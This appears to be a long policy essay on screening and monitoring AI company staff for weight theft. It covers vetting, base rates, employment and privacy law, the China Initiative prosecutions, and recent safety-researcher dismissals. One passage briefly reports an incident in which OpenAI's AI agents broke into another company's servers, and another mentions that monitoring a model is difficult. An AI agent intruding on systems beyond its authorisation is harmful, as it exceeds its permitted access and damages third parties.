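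*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, July 2026) starts from export law. Letting a foreign employee see controlled technology counts as an export to that person's country, even inside an American office. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

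Khawam and Schnabel want to avoid such blanket exclusions by matching the depth of vetting to what a person can reach:

- Most foreign staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or hacking, would have a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with nationals or business ties.
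- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

This is a sensible way to limit how many people go through intrusive checks, but the review of contacts will mostly find family ties. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to figures the article cites, and 38 percent of those publishing at top AI conferences took their first degree in China. An engineer who visits parents in Nanjing every spring has regular travel and continuing contact. An American-born colleague who is selling secrets may have neither, and a review limited to foreign staff would not cover that colleague.

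Automating the review could introduce other mistakes. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) describes plans to use AI to check the foreign ties of academics with US defence funding. Former intelligence officials and academics warn that such software can get wrong when a research partnership took place and what it involved. For example, it could treat a paper written with a Beijing laboratory in 2015 as a current tie.

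The most intrusive proposals involve examining people's character and finances. Michael Evanoff, chief security officer at the camera company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, recommends that firms with a role in national security look into recruits' social lives, finances and social media, give them polygraph tests where necessary, and keep checking their finances after they join. Employers could also use personality tests to identify people who are unusually resentful or manipulative, or monitor staff for signs of stress.

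The table applies four of these checks to the invented company, with the usual base rate of 1 in 2,000 in every group. It assumes that an adverse finding, a contact or a debt is twice as common among thieves as among innocent people, and that a personality test flags 10% of innocent staff and 30% of thieves. These figures are guesses that favor the checks.

| Check | People covered | Innocent people flagged a year | Thieves expected among them | Who bears the errors |
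|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Screening every six months** | 200 with access to the weights | Up to 20 | 0.02 | The people the company trusts most |
| **Review of foreign contacts** | 300 foreign staff using unreleased models | 150 | 0.15 | Mostly staff from China and other listed countries |
| **Personality test** | All 4,000 | 400 | 0.6 | People with awkward or unusual personalities |
| **Yearly credit check** | All 4,000 | 200 | 0.2 | People who have been ill, divorced or poor |

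Each check has a precision of 0.1 to 0.15 percent, which under the earlier thresholds barely justifies a discreet look at someone's logs. The main argument for the first check is that the 200 people it covers could do the most harm, so catching a thief among them brings a larger benefit. No similar argument supports giving 4,000 people a personality test.

The same test would work even less well at the hiring stage than it seems, and rejected applicants would have no chance to prove it wrong. If the company tested 600 applicants a year and rejected everyone flagged, it would turn away about 60 people and keep out 0.09 thieves on average, or one thief for every 670 people rejected.

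Screening files can become a security risk, because a foreign recruiter would especially want a list of which researchers have debts, affairs or relatives in China. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Huxiu reports that the security company Cathedral, in an authorised test of Anthropic's defences, got into third-party software that Anthropic uses for personnel and other matters. Within 12 hours Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, salaries and job offers. Anthropic said the test reached "limited" systems and no model weights or code.

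### Background checks and lie detectors

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a report on someone from an outside agency. The employer must first tell the person in a separate document and get written permission. Before using the report to deny the person a job or promotion, or to remove them from their current position, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. It must send a second notice afterwards. The advance copy gives an engineer the chance to point out, for example, that a fraud conviction in the report belongs to someone else with the same name.

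The Act has two large gaps. It does not generally cover a company that uses its own staff to analyse its own logs, so most behavioural analytics falls outside it. It also exempts many investigations that outside firms carry out into suspected employee misconduct. In these cases, the employer can investigate without the employee's knowledge or permission, and only has to give the employee a summary of the findings after taking action.

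In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover scores that outside vendors produce by monitoring workers. It withdrew the advice in May 2025, but the Act did not change, so a court could still find that it covers scores from a vendor that pools workers' data from several employers.

California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, has additional rules. Under its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, a company that orders an outside background check must describe the check's nature and scope in writing, get the person's written consent, and let them ask for a copy. Khawam and Schnabel cite Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons told the Senate that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment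 with the candidate.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state rules for a few defined roles. Under either change, applicants would lose the chance to correct a mistake. A researcher rejected on a secret recommendation might not get the reasons or the hearing that contractor staff with security clearances can get, and the company could not check the recommendation.

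The California act makes an exception for suspected misconduct, so it restrains routine screening more than it restrains an inquiry into a particular person. Other state rules limit what a routine check may look for:

- **Criminal records.** Under California's Fair Chance Act, employers must make a conditional offer before asking. To withdraw the offer, they must assess how the offence relates to the job and give the applicant at least five business days to respond. OpenAI's notice promises to follow this law and similar local ones.
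- **Credit reports.** California forbids most employers to use them, but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets. AI researchers probably fall within the exemption, while a receptionist would not.
- **Personal accounts.** Employers may not ask staff to reveal private messages or social media, unless they reasonably believe the content is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. They may then use it only for that investigation or related proceedings. The legality of opening a researcher's phone would depend largely on how good the reason was and on whether the researcher agreed.

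The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans nearly all private employers from even suggesting a polygraph test to applicants or staff. A narrow exception allows testing during an ongoing investigation of a loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what was taken and the employer reasonably suspects them. Even then, the employer cannot punish someone based on the test alone, which is close to what the National Research Council recommended. Following Evanoff's advice as a routine part of hiring would therefore be illegal.

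Personality tests can violate disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical examinations before a job offer, and in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that a well-known psychological test counted as one because it could reveal mental illness. Tests of ordinary traits remain legal. Employers may ask current staff about their mental health only if the questions relate to the job and meet a business need, so a programme that monitors everyone for stress would be hard to defend.

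### National origin and citizenship

US law treats national origin and citizenship separately. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin, which protects an engineer born in Shanghai whatever passport they hold. The Immigration and Nationality Act bans employers from preferring one citizenship status over another in hiring and firing, but this protects only citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. An engineer on a temporary work visa is therefore protected against discrimination by national origin but not by citizenship status.

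Both laws let a company turn someone down on security grounds if a law, an executive order or a federal contract requires it, for example because the job needs a clearance. A company's own worries about China do not qualify. Employers often make mistakes with export controls, which treat permanent residents and refugees the same as citizens. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 in penalties after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on non-citizens.

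An AI company may ask every member of the weights team about outside jobs, foreign payments and approaches from foreign officials. It would take a serious legal risk if it asked only the members born in China, or if its software added points to a person's score for their birthplace. The legal risk of a travel rule falls between the two. A rule to flag everyone who logs in from China doesn't mention origin, but it will mostly flag people with family there.

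In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop prioritizing cases about neutral rules with unequal effects. Employees can still bring these cases, and California enforces its own discrimination law. State regulations in force since October 2025 apply that law to automated systems used in employment decisions, including computer-based personality tests, and require employers to keep related records for four years. A company that compares how often it flags employees of different nationalities would find unequal effects before a court did.

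### California's rules on employee data

The California Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees since January 2023. A company has to tell staff what personal information it collects, why, and how long it intends to keep it, and it can collect only what is proportionate to that purpose. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, although the company can refuse to delete what it needs for security. A company that keeps a file after closing an inquiry therefore needs a reason to keep it and a planned date for deleting it.

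New regulations under the Act, in effect since January 2026, require a written risk assessment before a company uses automated processing to infer things like an employee's reliability, behaviour or movements from systematic observation. That description appears to fit behavioural analytics closely. Companies have until the end of 2027 to assess systems they were already using.

From 1 January 2027, further rules will apply to employers that let software make significant decisions, such as suspension or dismissal, with no real human involvement. These employers will have to notify staff beforehand, explain how the system works when asked, and in many cases let staff opt out or appeal to a person. They may leave out details that would help someone evade security.

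The rules do not apply if a person truly makes the decision. That person must know how to interpret the score, have the authority to disagree with it, and consider other information. An analyst who checks the work ticket and where a copy was sent meets that standard, but one who suspends everyone scoring above 95 does not. A system that cuts off an engineer's access at midnight also fails to meet it if losing access amounts to a suspension.

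### Europe and the Bărbulescu judgment

In Europe, by contrast, an employer needs a justification to monitor staff at all. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK version that applies to Google DeepMind's London staff, consent is rarely enough, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. Companies usually rely on a "legitimate interest" instead, which they have to weigh against the privacy of the people they monitor. They generally have to complete a written impact assessment before they begin systematic monitoring. They can check criminal records only where national law allows it, so a company can't simply extend an American screening contract to its Paris office.

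The EU also restricts decisions made solely by software if they seriously affect someone. The UK loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people there can still ask for a human to review the decision.

The leading judgment on workplace monitoring concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer who ran a Yahoo Messenger account for his employer's customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007. It produced a 45-page transcript, including intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of its computers. He had known that personal use was forbidden. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, because they had not properly examined several questions:

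- whether the company had told him beforehand that it might monitor his messages, and how;
- how much it monitored, and whether it needed to read the content;
- what specific reason it had, and whether something less intrusive would have worked;
- what the monitoring led to, and what safeguards he had.

A ban on personal use of work systems does not count as a warning about monitoring. For an AI company, this means telling staff in London or Zurich that it logs their file transfers, and checking the sizes and destinations of those transfers before opening anyone's messages.

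The court allows secret monitoring in some circumstances. In 2019 it sided with a Spanish supermarket that hid cameras above its tills for ten days after finding large unexplained losses. The judges gave weight to the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and to the short duration of the monitoring. A company that knows someone has taken a file has a much stronger case for secret monitoring than one that records all its staff in case someone takes one.

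Monitoring for stress or family trouble carries the greatest legal risk. In 2020 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

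### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

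The protection does not cover telling a journalist or a friend at another laboratory, so contact with an outside researcher, like that reported in the OpenAI case, would not qualify by itself. It also does not cover most engineers, although an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. Federal law also gives people immunity for passing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

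SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties". They must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the law will do little to establish how often weights are stolen without causing such harm.

Whistleblowers are among the hardest cases for monitoring software. Someone preparing a report may copy internal documents late at night, open files outside their project, seem unhappy at work and talk to a stranger on an encrypted app. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign theft. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking information. Huxiu reports that he considers the dismissal political.

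If a protected employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A dated record of what the analyst knew might help prove this, but a high risk score would be weak evidence. The company also has to keep its investigators away from the reporting channel's logs, because anyone who can see who opened the form shortly before an anonymous report arrived can work out who sent it.

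## What suspicion and monitoring cost researchers

Most legal protections help an employee only after an accusation, which can do a lot of damage before anyone disproves it. No public statistics measure that damage at AI companies. The best evidence comes from American universities, where the government spent several years looking for scientists who were secretly helping China, and from psychologists' studies of monitored workers.

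### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. It also charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many of these cases concerned a Chinese job or grant that a scientist had left off a form. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

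The Justice Department never defined what counted as a China Initiative case, so journalists at MIT Technology Review compiled their own list. By December 2021 they had counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, about 75 percent of which had not led to a conviction, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025). Some cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of US courts, so the figure doesn't show that 75 percent of the defendants were innocent. But it is a poor record given that agents and prosecutors had reviewed the evidence before charging anyone, which is far more checking than a company's flags get.

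About 90 percent of the cases involved people of Chinese descent, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. Investigators were looking mainly for ties to China, so this figure doesn't show that people of Chinese descent broke the rules more often than others.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that some of the convictions were for clear espionage and theft. Others were for seemingly minor administrative breaches. Emily Weinstein, an analyst there, argued that the department should separate the two kinds of case, because treating dishonest paperwork as spying did more harm than good.

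### Four scientists and the facts that looked suspicious

Two of the most widely discussed false accusations came before the China Initiative. Sherry Chen forecast floods for the National Weather Service in Ohio. On a visit to China in 2012, she met a former classmate, by then a senior water official, who asked how the United States paid for repairs to its reservoirs. When she got home, she looked for an answer, sent him some public information, and used a colleague's password to look at a government database of dams.

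Federal agents arrested Chen in October 2014. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following March, a week before the trial, but her employer dismissed her anyway. An administrative judge ruled in 2018 that she had suffered a gross injustice and should have her job back. The government appealed and settled only in 2022, for about $1.8 million. Using someone else's password breaks the rules, but honest people in many offices do it.

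Armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the head of the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia, at his home in May 2015. Prosecutors said he had e-mailed colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films that he had agreed to keep confidential. The e-mails described a different device, from his own research. His lawyers got statements from experts, including an inventor of the pocket heater, and prosecutors dropped the case in September.

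The other two cases were part of the China Initiative. In January 2021 agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and prosecutors accused him of hiding his links with Chinese institutions from the US Department of Energy. Some of those links were unpaid or occasional advisory work, the kind senior professors do all over the world. Within a week, close to 200 people had signed a faculty letter defending him, and MIT said it would pay his legal costs, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after learning that the department had not required him to disclose the links.

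Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, had a part-time post at a university in Beijing. Prosecutors said he had concealed it to get money from NASA, which is barred from funding joint projects with China. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted giving Hu's university false information that linked him to the Chinese military. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict. In September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu without a second trial, finding no evidence that he meant to cheat NASA. The university had dismissed him by then, and he did not return to work until 2022.

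In all four cases, the fact that looked suspicious was true. Xi did send technical drawings to China, and Hu did have a second job there. Investigators misinterpreted those facts, and in at least two cases the right person could have corrected them quickly. An engineer who knew the pocket heater could have looked at Xi's drawings, and a grants officer could have read Gang Chen's form. Likewise, before an AI company accuses someone of copying model weights, it should ask an engineer who knows the files whether they are weights.

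These cases show how long the effects of a false accusation can last. Sherry Chen spent less than five months under criminal charges and more than seven years fighting her employer. The cases are well known because they collapsed, so they can't show how often false accusations happen.

### A survey of frightened scientists

Accusations also affect people who are never accused. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey between December 2021 and March 2022.

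| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **Would like to contribute to US leadership in science** | 89% |
| **Don't feel safe as an academic researcher** | 72% |
| **Worry about collaborating with China** | 65% |
| **Have thought about leaving the United States** | 61% |
| **Want to avoid federal grants, among those who have held them** | 45% |
| **Are afraid of doing research** | 42% |

The people who wanted to avoid grants mostly feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. That fear is a reasonable response to cases like Gang Chen's and has nothing to do with wanting to hide anything.

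The survey is seriously limited because it used a convenience sample (people the organisers could easily reach) and because frightened people had more reason to answer. If people who felt unsafe were twice as likely to respond as those who felt safe, the true share who felt unsafe would be 56 percent, not the reported 72 percent. Some frightened people may also have been too nervous to answer, which would have lowered the reported share.

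The survey also can't show what caused the fear, because it took place during a wave of anti-Asian violence in the pandemic and had no earlier results or comparison group of other scientists. It also measured fear rather than danger. Any one scientist of Chinese descent had a tiny chance of arrest, since prosecutors charged about two dozen academics in a country with many thousands of such scientists. But fear is itself a harm, and it can change what people do even when the danger is small. If an AI company publicly dismisses three people, it may likewise frighten hundreds of others.

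Evidence on departures is somewhat better because it doesn't depend on who answers a questionnaire. People who tell a survey they have thought about leaving are also much more likely to stay than to go. Xie and colleagues tracked scientists through the institutions listed on their papers. After 2018, departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75 percent, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy. But departures had been rising before 2018, and Chinese universities were offering generous salaries and laboratories, so some of these scientists would have left without the China Initiative.

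### What happened to their research

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of US medical research, also began asking universities about scientists who might have hidden foreign support. By July 2021 these inquiries involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 percent of the disclosed cases concerned China. Some of the scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

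In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied the effect on life scientists in general. They compared 35,140 scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much the gap between two groups changes after an event. It assumes the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, which is plausible here because the two groups followed similar trends before 2018.

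Afterwards, the scientists with Chinese collaborators published 2.1 percent fewer papers than expected, and citations of their papers fell by 10.1 percent. The drop in publications is small: for someone who publishes six papers a year, it means one fewer every eight years. The drop in citations is larger but harder to interpret. The scientists' papers may have become less useful, or others may have become less willing to cite them, and Jia and colleagues couldn't tell which.

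The pandemic might explain part of the decline, though the decline began in 2019. The most important finding for an employer is that the effect spread widely. It was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than at others. The 214 scientists are equivalent to only 0.6 percent of the group with Chinese collaborators, so most of the 10 percent fall in the whole group's citations must have come from people nobody was investigating.

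Interviews with 12 scientists suggest how this happened. NIH had suspended funding for two of them for several years, and one had nearly closed a laboratory. Most of the others had become reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Some had lost access to equipment there or to a source of good graduate students, and several had changed research topics. Interviewees of Chinese heritage felt this most strongly. Twelve people are too few to represent the profession, but their accounts are consistent with the publication data.

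According to *Pandora's Box*, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli acknowledged in 2024 that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, who might feel "targeted and alienated".

I wouldn't apply the 10 percent figure to an AI company. The government controlled these scientists' funding and could prosecute them, and their colleagues' arrests were widely reported. A quiet check of one engineer's logs shouldn't affect anyone else. But if colleagues find out about an inquiry, the harm counted in the earlier threshold calculation should include researchers who stop answering e-mails from old classmates in Beijing.

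### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Monitoring has downsides for all employees, including those the software never flags. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly in call centres and laboratories, and two groups have pooled the results of many studies in meta-analyses.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples and reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The last two columns below show each correlation as the share of people who would score above the overall median, assuming equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored people and a bell-shaped spread of scores.

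| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Monitored people above the median | Unmonitored people above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stress** | 0.11 | 54% | 46% |
| **Job satisfaction** | −0.10 | 46% | 54% |
| **Counterproductive behaviour** | 0.09 | 54% | 46% |
| **Performance** | −0.01 | 50% | 50% |

These effects are small. Monitoring accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in stress between people, so a bad manager or a sick child probably matters far more. But a small average effect can still matter in a large workforce. Suppose 10 percent of the invented company's 4,000 staff, or 400 people, would be badly stressed without monitoring. If monitoring everyone to look for two thieves raised stress by the amount in the table, about 580 people would be badly stressed, an increase of 180.

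This estimate assumes that monitoring causes the stress, but in many field studies, stressful workplaces may be more likely to monitor their staff. On the other hand, Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects on satisfaction, stress and performance in real jobs. The students in one experiment, for example, had no career at stake when they put pegs in a box for five minutes.

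The final version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), published in 2023, combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring raised stress whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was less invasive and their employer was more open about it.

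Most of these studies looked at performance monitoring, such as counting calls or keystrokes, whereas an AI company that logs file transfers isn't measuring how hard people work. Security logging may therefore be less stressful, especially if staff rarely think about it. That difference would disappear if managers could use the logs to see who started late. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback make the effects of monitoring worse, which is a good reason to keep security data out of performance reviews.

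### Can monitoring increase rule-breaking?

Siegel and colleagues found that monitored people misbehaved slightly more, so the study gives employers no evidence that better behavior offsets the extra stress. Misbehavior here covers everything from working slowly to humiliating a colleague, and earlier studies had disagreed about whether monitoring increases or reduces it. The correlation could also arise because employers with badly behaved staff monitor more.

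An experiment can separate these explanations. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2021), in *Stripped of Agency*, first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions and stealing office equipment. The researchers then gave about 200 other employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The employees who were told this cheated more than the others.

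Their explanation is that people who are watched feel less responsible for their own conduct and rely less on their conscience. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

The second study is stronger evidence of cause and effect because the researchers decided who was monitored. But it measured cheating on a short task with little at stake, whereas stealing model weights takes planning and can lead to prison, so it doesn't show that behavioural analytics would lead employees to steal them. A more plausible risk is that engineers who resent the monitoring become careless, for example by moving work onto personal laptops where the company can't see it. That would make the company less secure and create more activity that looks like theft.

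### Positive deterrence

The Software Engineering Institute, which wrote many of the monitoring rules described earlier, has also studied what it calls positive deterrence, which means giving people reasons to act in the organisation's interest instead of relying only on restrictions and the threat of punishment. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), by Moore and colleagues, examines how engaged people are in their jobs, how connected they feel to their co-workers, and how far they believe the organisation values them and cares about their wellbeing, a belief psychologists call perceived organisational support.

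The institute asked people who run insider-threat programmes about conditions in their organisations and how often insiders misbehaved. Those who rated their organisations as more supportive of employees reported less misconduct, and this link was stronger than the links for engagement or connectedness. This may be because people respond to good treatment with loyalty, or because supported employees are more likely to ask for help when they run into debt or a dispute with a manager.

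The evidence is weak. Only about two dozen organisations took part, and with so few, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.4 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The same person often judged both how supportive the organisation was and how much misconduct it had, so generally optimistic respondents could produce the pattern even if support and misconduct were unrelated. Misconduct might also reduce support, because a company that has caught a thief may start treating its other employees with suspicion.

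Support probably wouldn't stop the most dangerous thieves either. CERT's "ambitious leaders" had rarely shown any dissatisfaction with their jobs. A kind manager won't dissuade someone who wants to found a competitor, or someone whose parents are being threatened by a foreign government, though that person might at least tell the manager about the threat.

Still, an untested support programme has a big advantage over an untested monitoring rule. A monitoring rule that catches no thieves only flags innocent people, whereas a fair way to dispute a refused promotion benefits employees even if it prevents no thefts.

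### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

People who worry most about a company's safety may also be the most exposed to a leak inquiry, since they have reasons to write critical documents and discuss them with outsiders. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on safety. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it was unclear what either man had allegedly leaked.

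Aschenbrenner gave his side two months later in an interview, which thezvi discussed at length in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI could not protect its secrets from foreign spies, and that he shared it with board members after a major security incident a few weeks later. Human resources then gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason.

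The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing ideas like this was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a passage about its planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought this planning was no secret because the company's leaders had talked publicly about similar dates.

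OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. It said it appreciated his raising them but disagreed with much of what he had since claimed about its work, including his description of its security. It also said that before he joined, it had dealt with a hack in early 2023 and told the board about it.

Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about whether it contained anything confidential and whether sending it was the real reason he was dismissed. Outsiders can't settle the first question without the document. Even proof of a leak wouldn't settle the second, because a company can have a valid complaint about a leak and also be glad to lose a critic, and it might have treated a less troublesome employee differently. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other researchers who had shared similar drafts, but it has published nothing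 about them.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had invited to examine the incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

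Each of the three described a different reason for the dismissal:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI had objected to his communication with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets. He denied sharing any.
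- **Wang** said that OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She said she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns and said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It told NPR that the problem went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

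According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the researchers were suspected of passing model designs to an outside expert over Signal. The three also denied being the source for an article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. Several violations by each person would be much stronger evidence than one ambiguous message. But frequent contact with METR is almost no evidence of whether Korbak leaked secrets (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), because anyone doing his job would have had it. The relevant question is whether he sent METR something it had no permission to see.

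Wang's explanation is even easier to check. If she asked for the access to be removed, there should be a dated ticket or message, and the mail server should show when she last opened the inbox. Her account would be supported if she never opened it after making the request, and OpenAI's if she kept opening it for no work reason. Accused employees usually can't get these records after losing access to company systems, which is a strong reason for the company to show them the evidence before dismissing them.

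The three said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. This is plausible, but they are in a dispute with their former employer, and no one has published a measurement of the effect. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives also took the concern seriously and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

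Any such fear would matter more at an AI company than at most employers, because the public depends on a few insiders for information about dangerous incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, points out that the companies alone decide what the public learns about these incidents. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident was an exception, and it required OpenAI staff to talk to outsiders. A written agreement on what an evaluator may see, available to both the evaluator and the staff, would protect the company's secrets and the employees who have to answer the evaluator's questions.

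### What theft and weak security cost

Security staff could fairly object that insiders harm researchers too. Whoever hid the recorder in OpenAI's conference room spied on everyone who spoke there. Someone who steals a training method can also deprive the people who developed it of credit, and perhaps of much of their shares' value.

Poor security can also destroy trust inside a company. In early 2023 a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details of the company's technology, though not from the systems that held or trained its models. Huxiu reports that OpenAI told its staff in April but did not inform the public or the police, because no customer data had been stolen and executives did not think a foreign government was involved. Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known people to lose a job in a leak inquiry, had wanted the board to take this kind of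 risk more seriously and tighten security.

Theft can also make companies less open. A company that can't trust its staff with secrets can tell them less, and one that believes an evaluator's contacts are leaking can stop inviting evaluators. Researchers who want METR to keep its access therefore have a strong interest in protecting OpenAI's confidential material.

The disclosure rules behind the failed China Initiative cases had a purpose. Allison Lerner, a former inspector general of the National Science Foundation, has argued that failing to disclose foreign ties is more than a technicality, The Daily Northwestern reports. A funding agency can't judge whether a scientist has time for a project if it doesn't know that the scientist has another job in Beijing. But prosecution is a very harsh way to enforce disclosure rules. In his editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022),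 the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that there was "scant evidence" that the illegal activity the initiative uncovered had been worth the distress and expense.

No one has estimated the harm from theft and the harm from suspicion on a common scale, and I don't think the existing data allow it. A single theft of a leading model could outweigh years of stress and lost collaborations. That justifies spending a lot to prevent theft, but not measures that harm people without preventing any. Xiaoxing Xi's arrest, for example, did not protect the pocket heater design he was accused of sharing. Limiting who can copy a model's weights makes theft harder without requiring anyone to decide which engineer looks suspicious.

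## Which numbers to report and when to act on them

If an AI company's leaders asked how many thefts there were last year, the answer would usually be zero, which may mean that nobody stole anything or that nobody noticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), at least two leading AI companies have lost research secrets to theft, and there are probably many similar cases that aren't public.

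A company can instead measure how well it guards the weights and how often it suspects the wrong people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0 percent for pairing its risk thresholds with numerical security targets. The company had promised to make it "extremely difficult" for criminals and other non-state actors to steal its weights, a promise that is hard to check without a number.

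### Six candidate indicators

| Indicator | Definition | Who acts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screening coverage** | People with access to the weights, including contractors, whose checks are complete and current ÷ everyone with that access. Report the number of overdue checks and the age of the oldest beside it | Screening team and whoever grants access | Expert advice |
| **Flag rate and workload** | Flags in the month per 1,000 staff. Report the hours needed to review them ÷ the analyst hours available beside it | The team that writes the rules | Calculation |
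| **Inquiries closed as innocent** | Inquiries that ended with a confirmed innocent explanation ÷ all inquiries that ended in the quarter | Head of the insider-risk team, with privacy staff | Judgement |
| **Completed leaver reviews** | People whose access ended on time and whose logs an analyst has reviewed ÷ everyone who left in the month before last | Human resources and IT | CERT's theft cases |
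| **Flag-rate ratio** | Share of one group that the system flagged in a year ÷ the same share for colleagues in similar roles | Legal and human resources | Judgement |
| **Successful appeals** | Appeals that reversed or softened a decision ÷ all appeals that ended in the year, with both counts | An executive outside security | Judgement |

Every one of these numbers can move for more than one reason, and someone who wants it to look better can usually arrange that.

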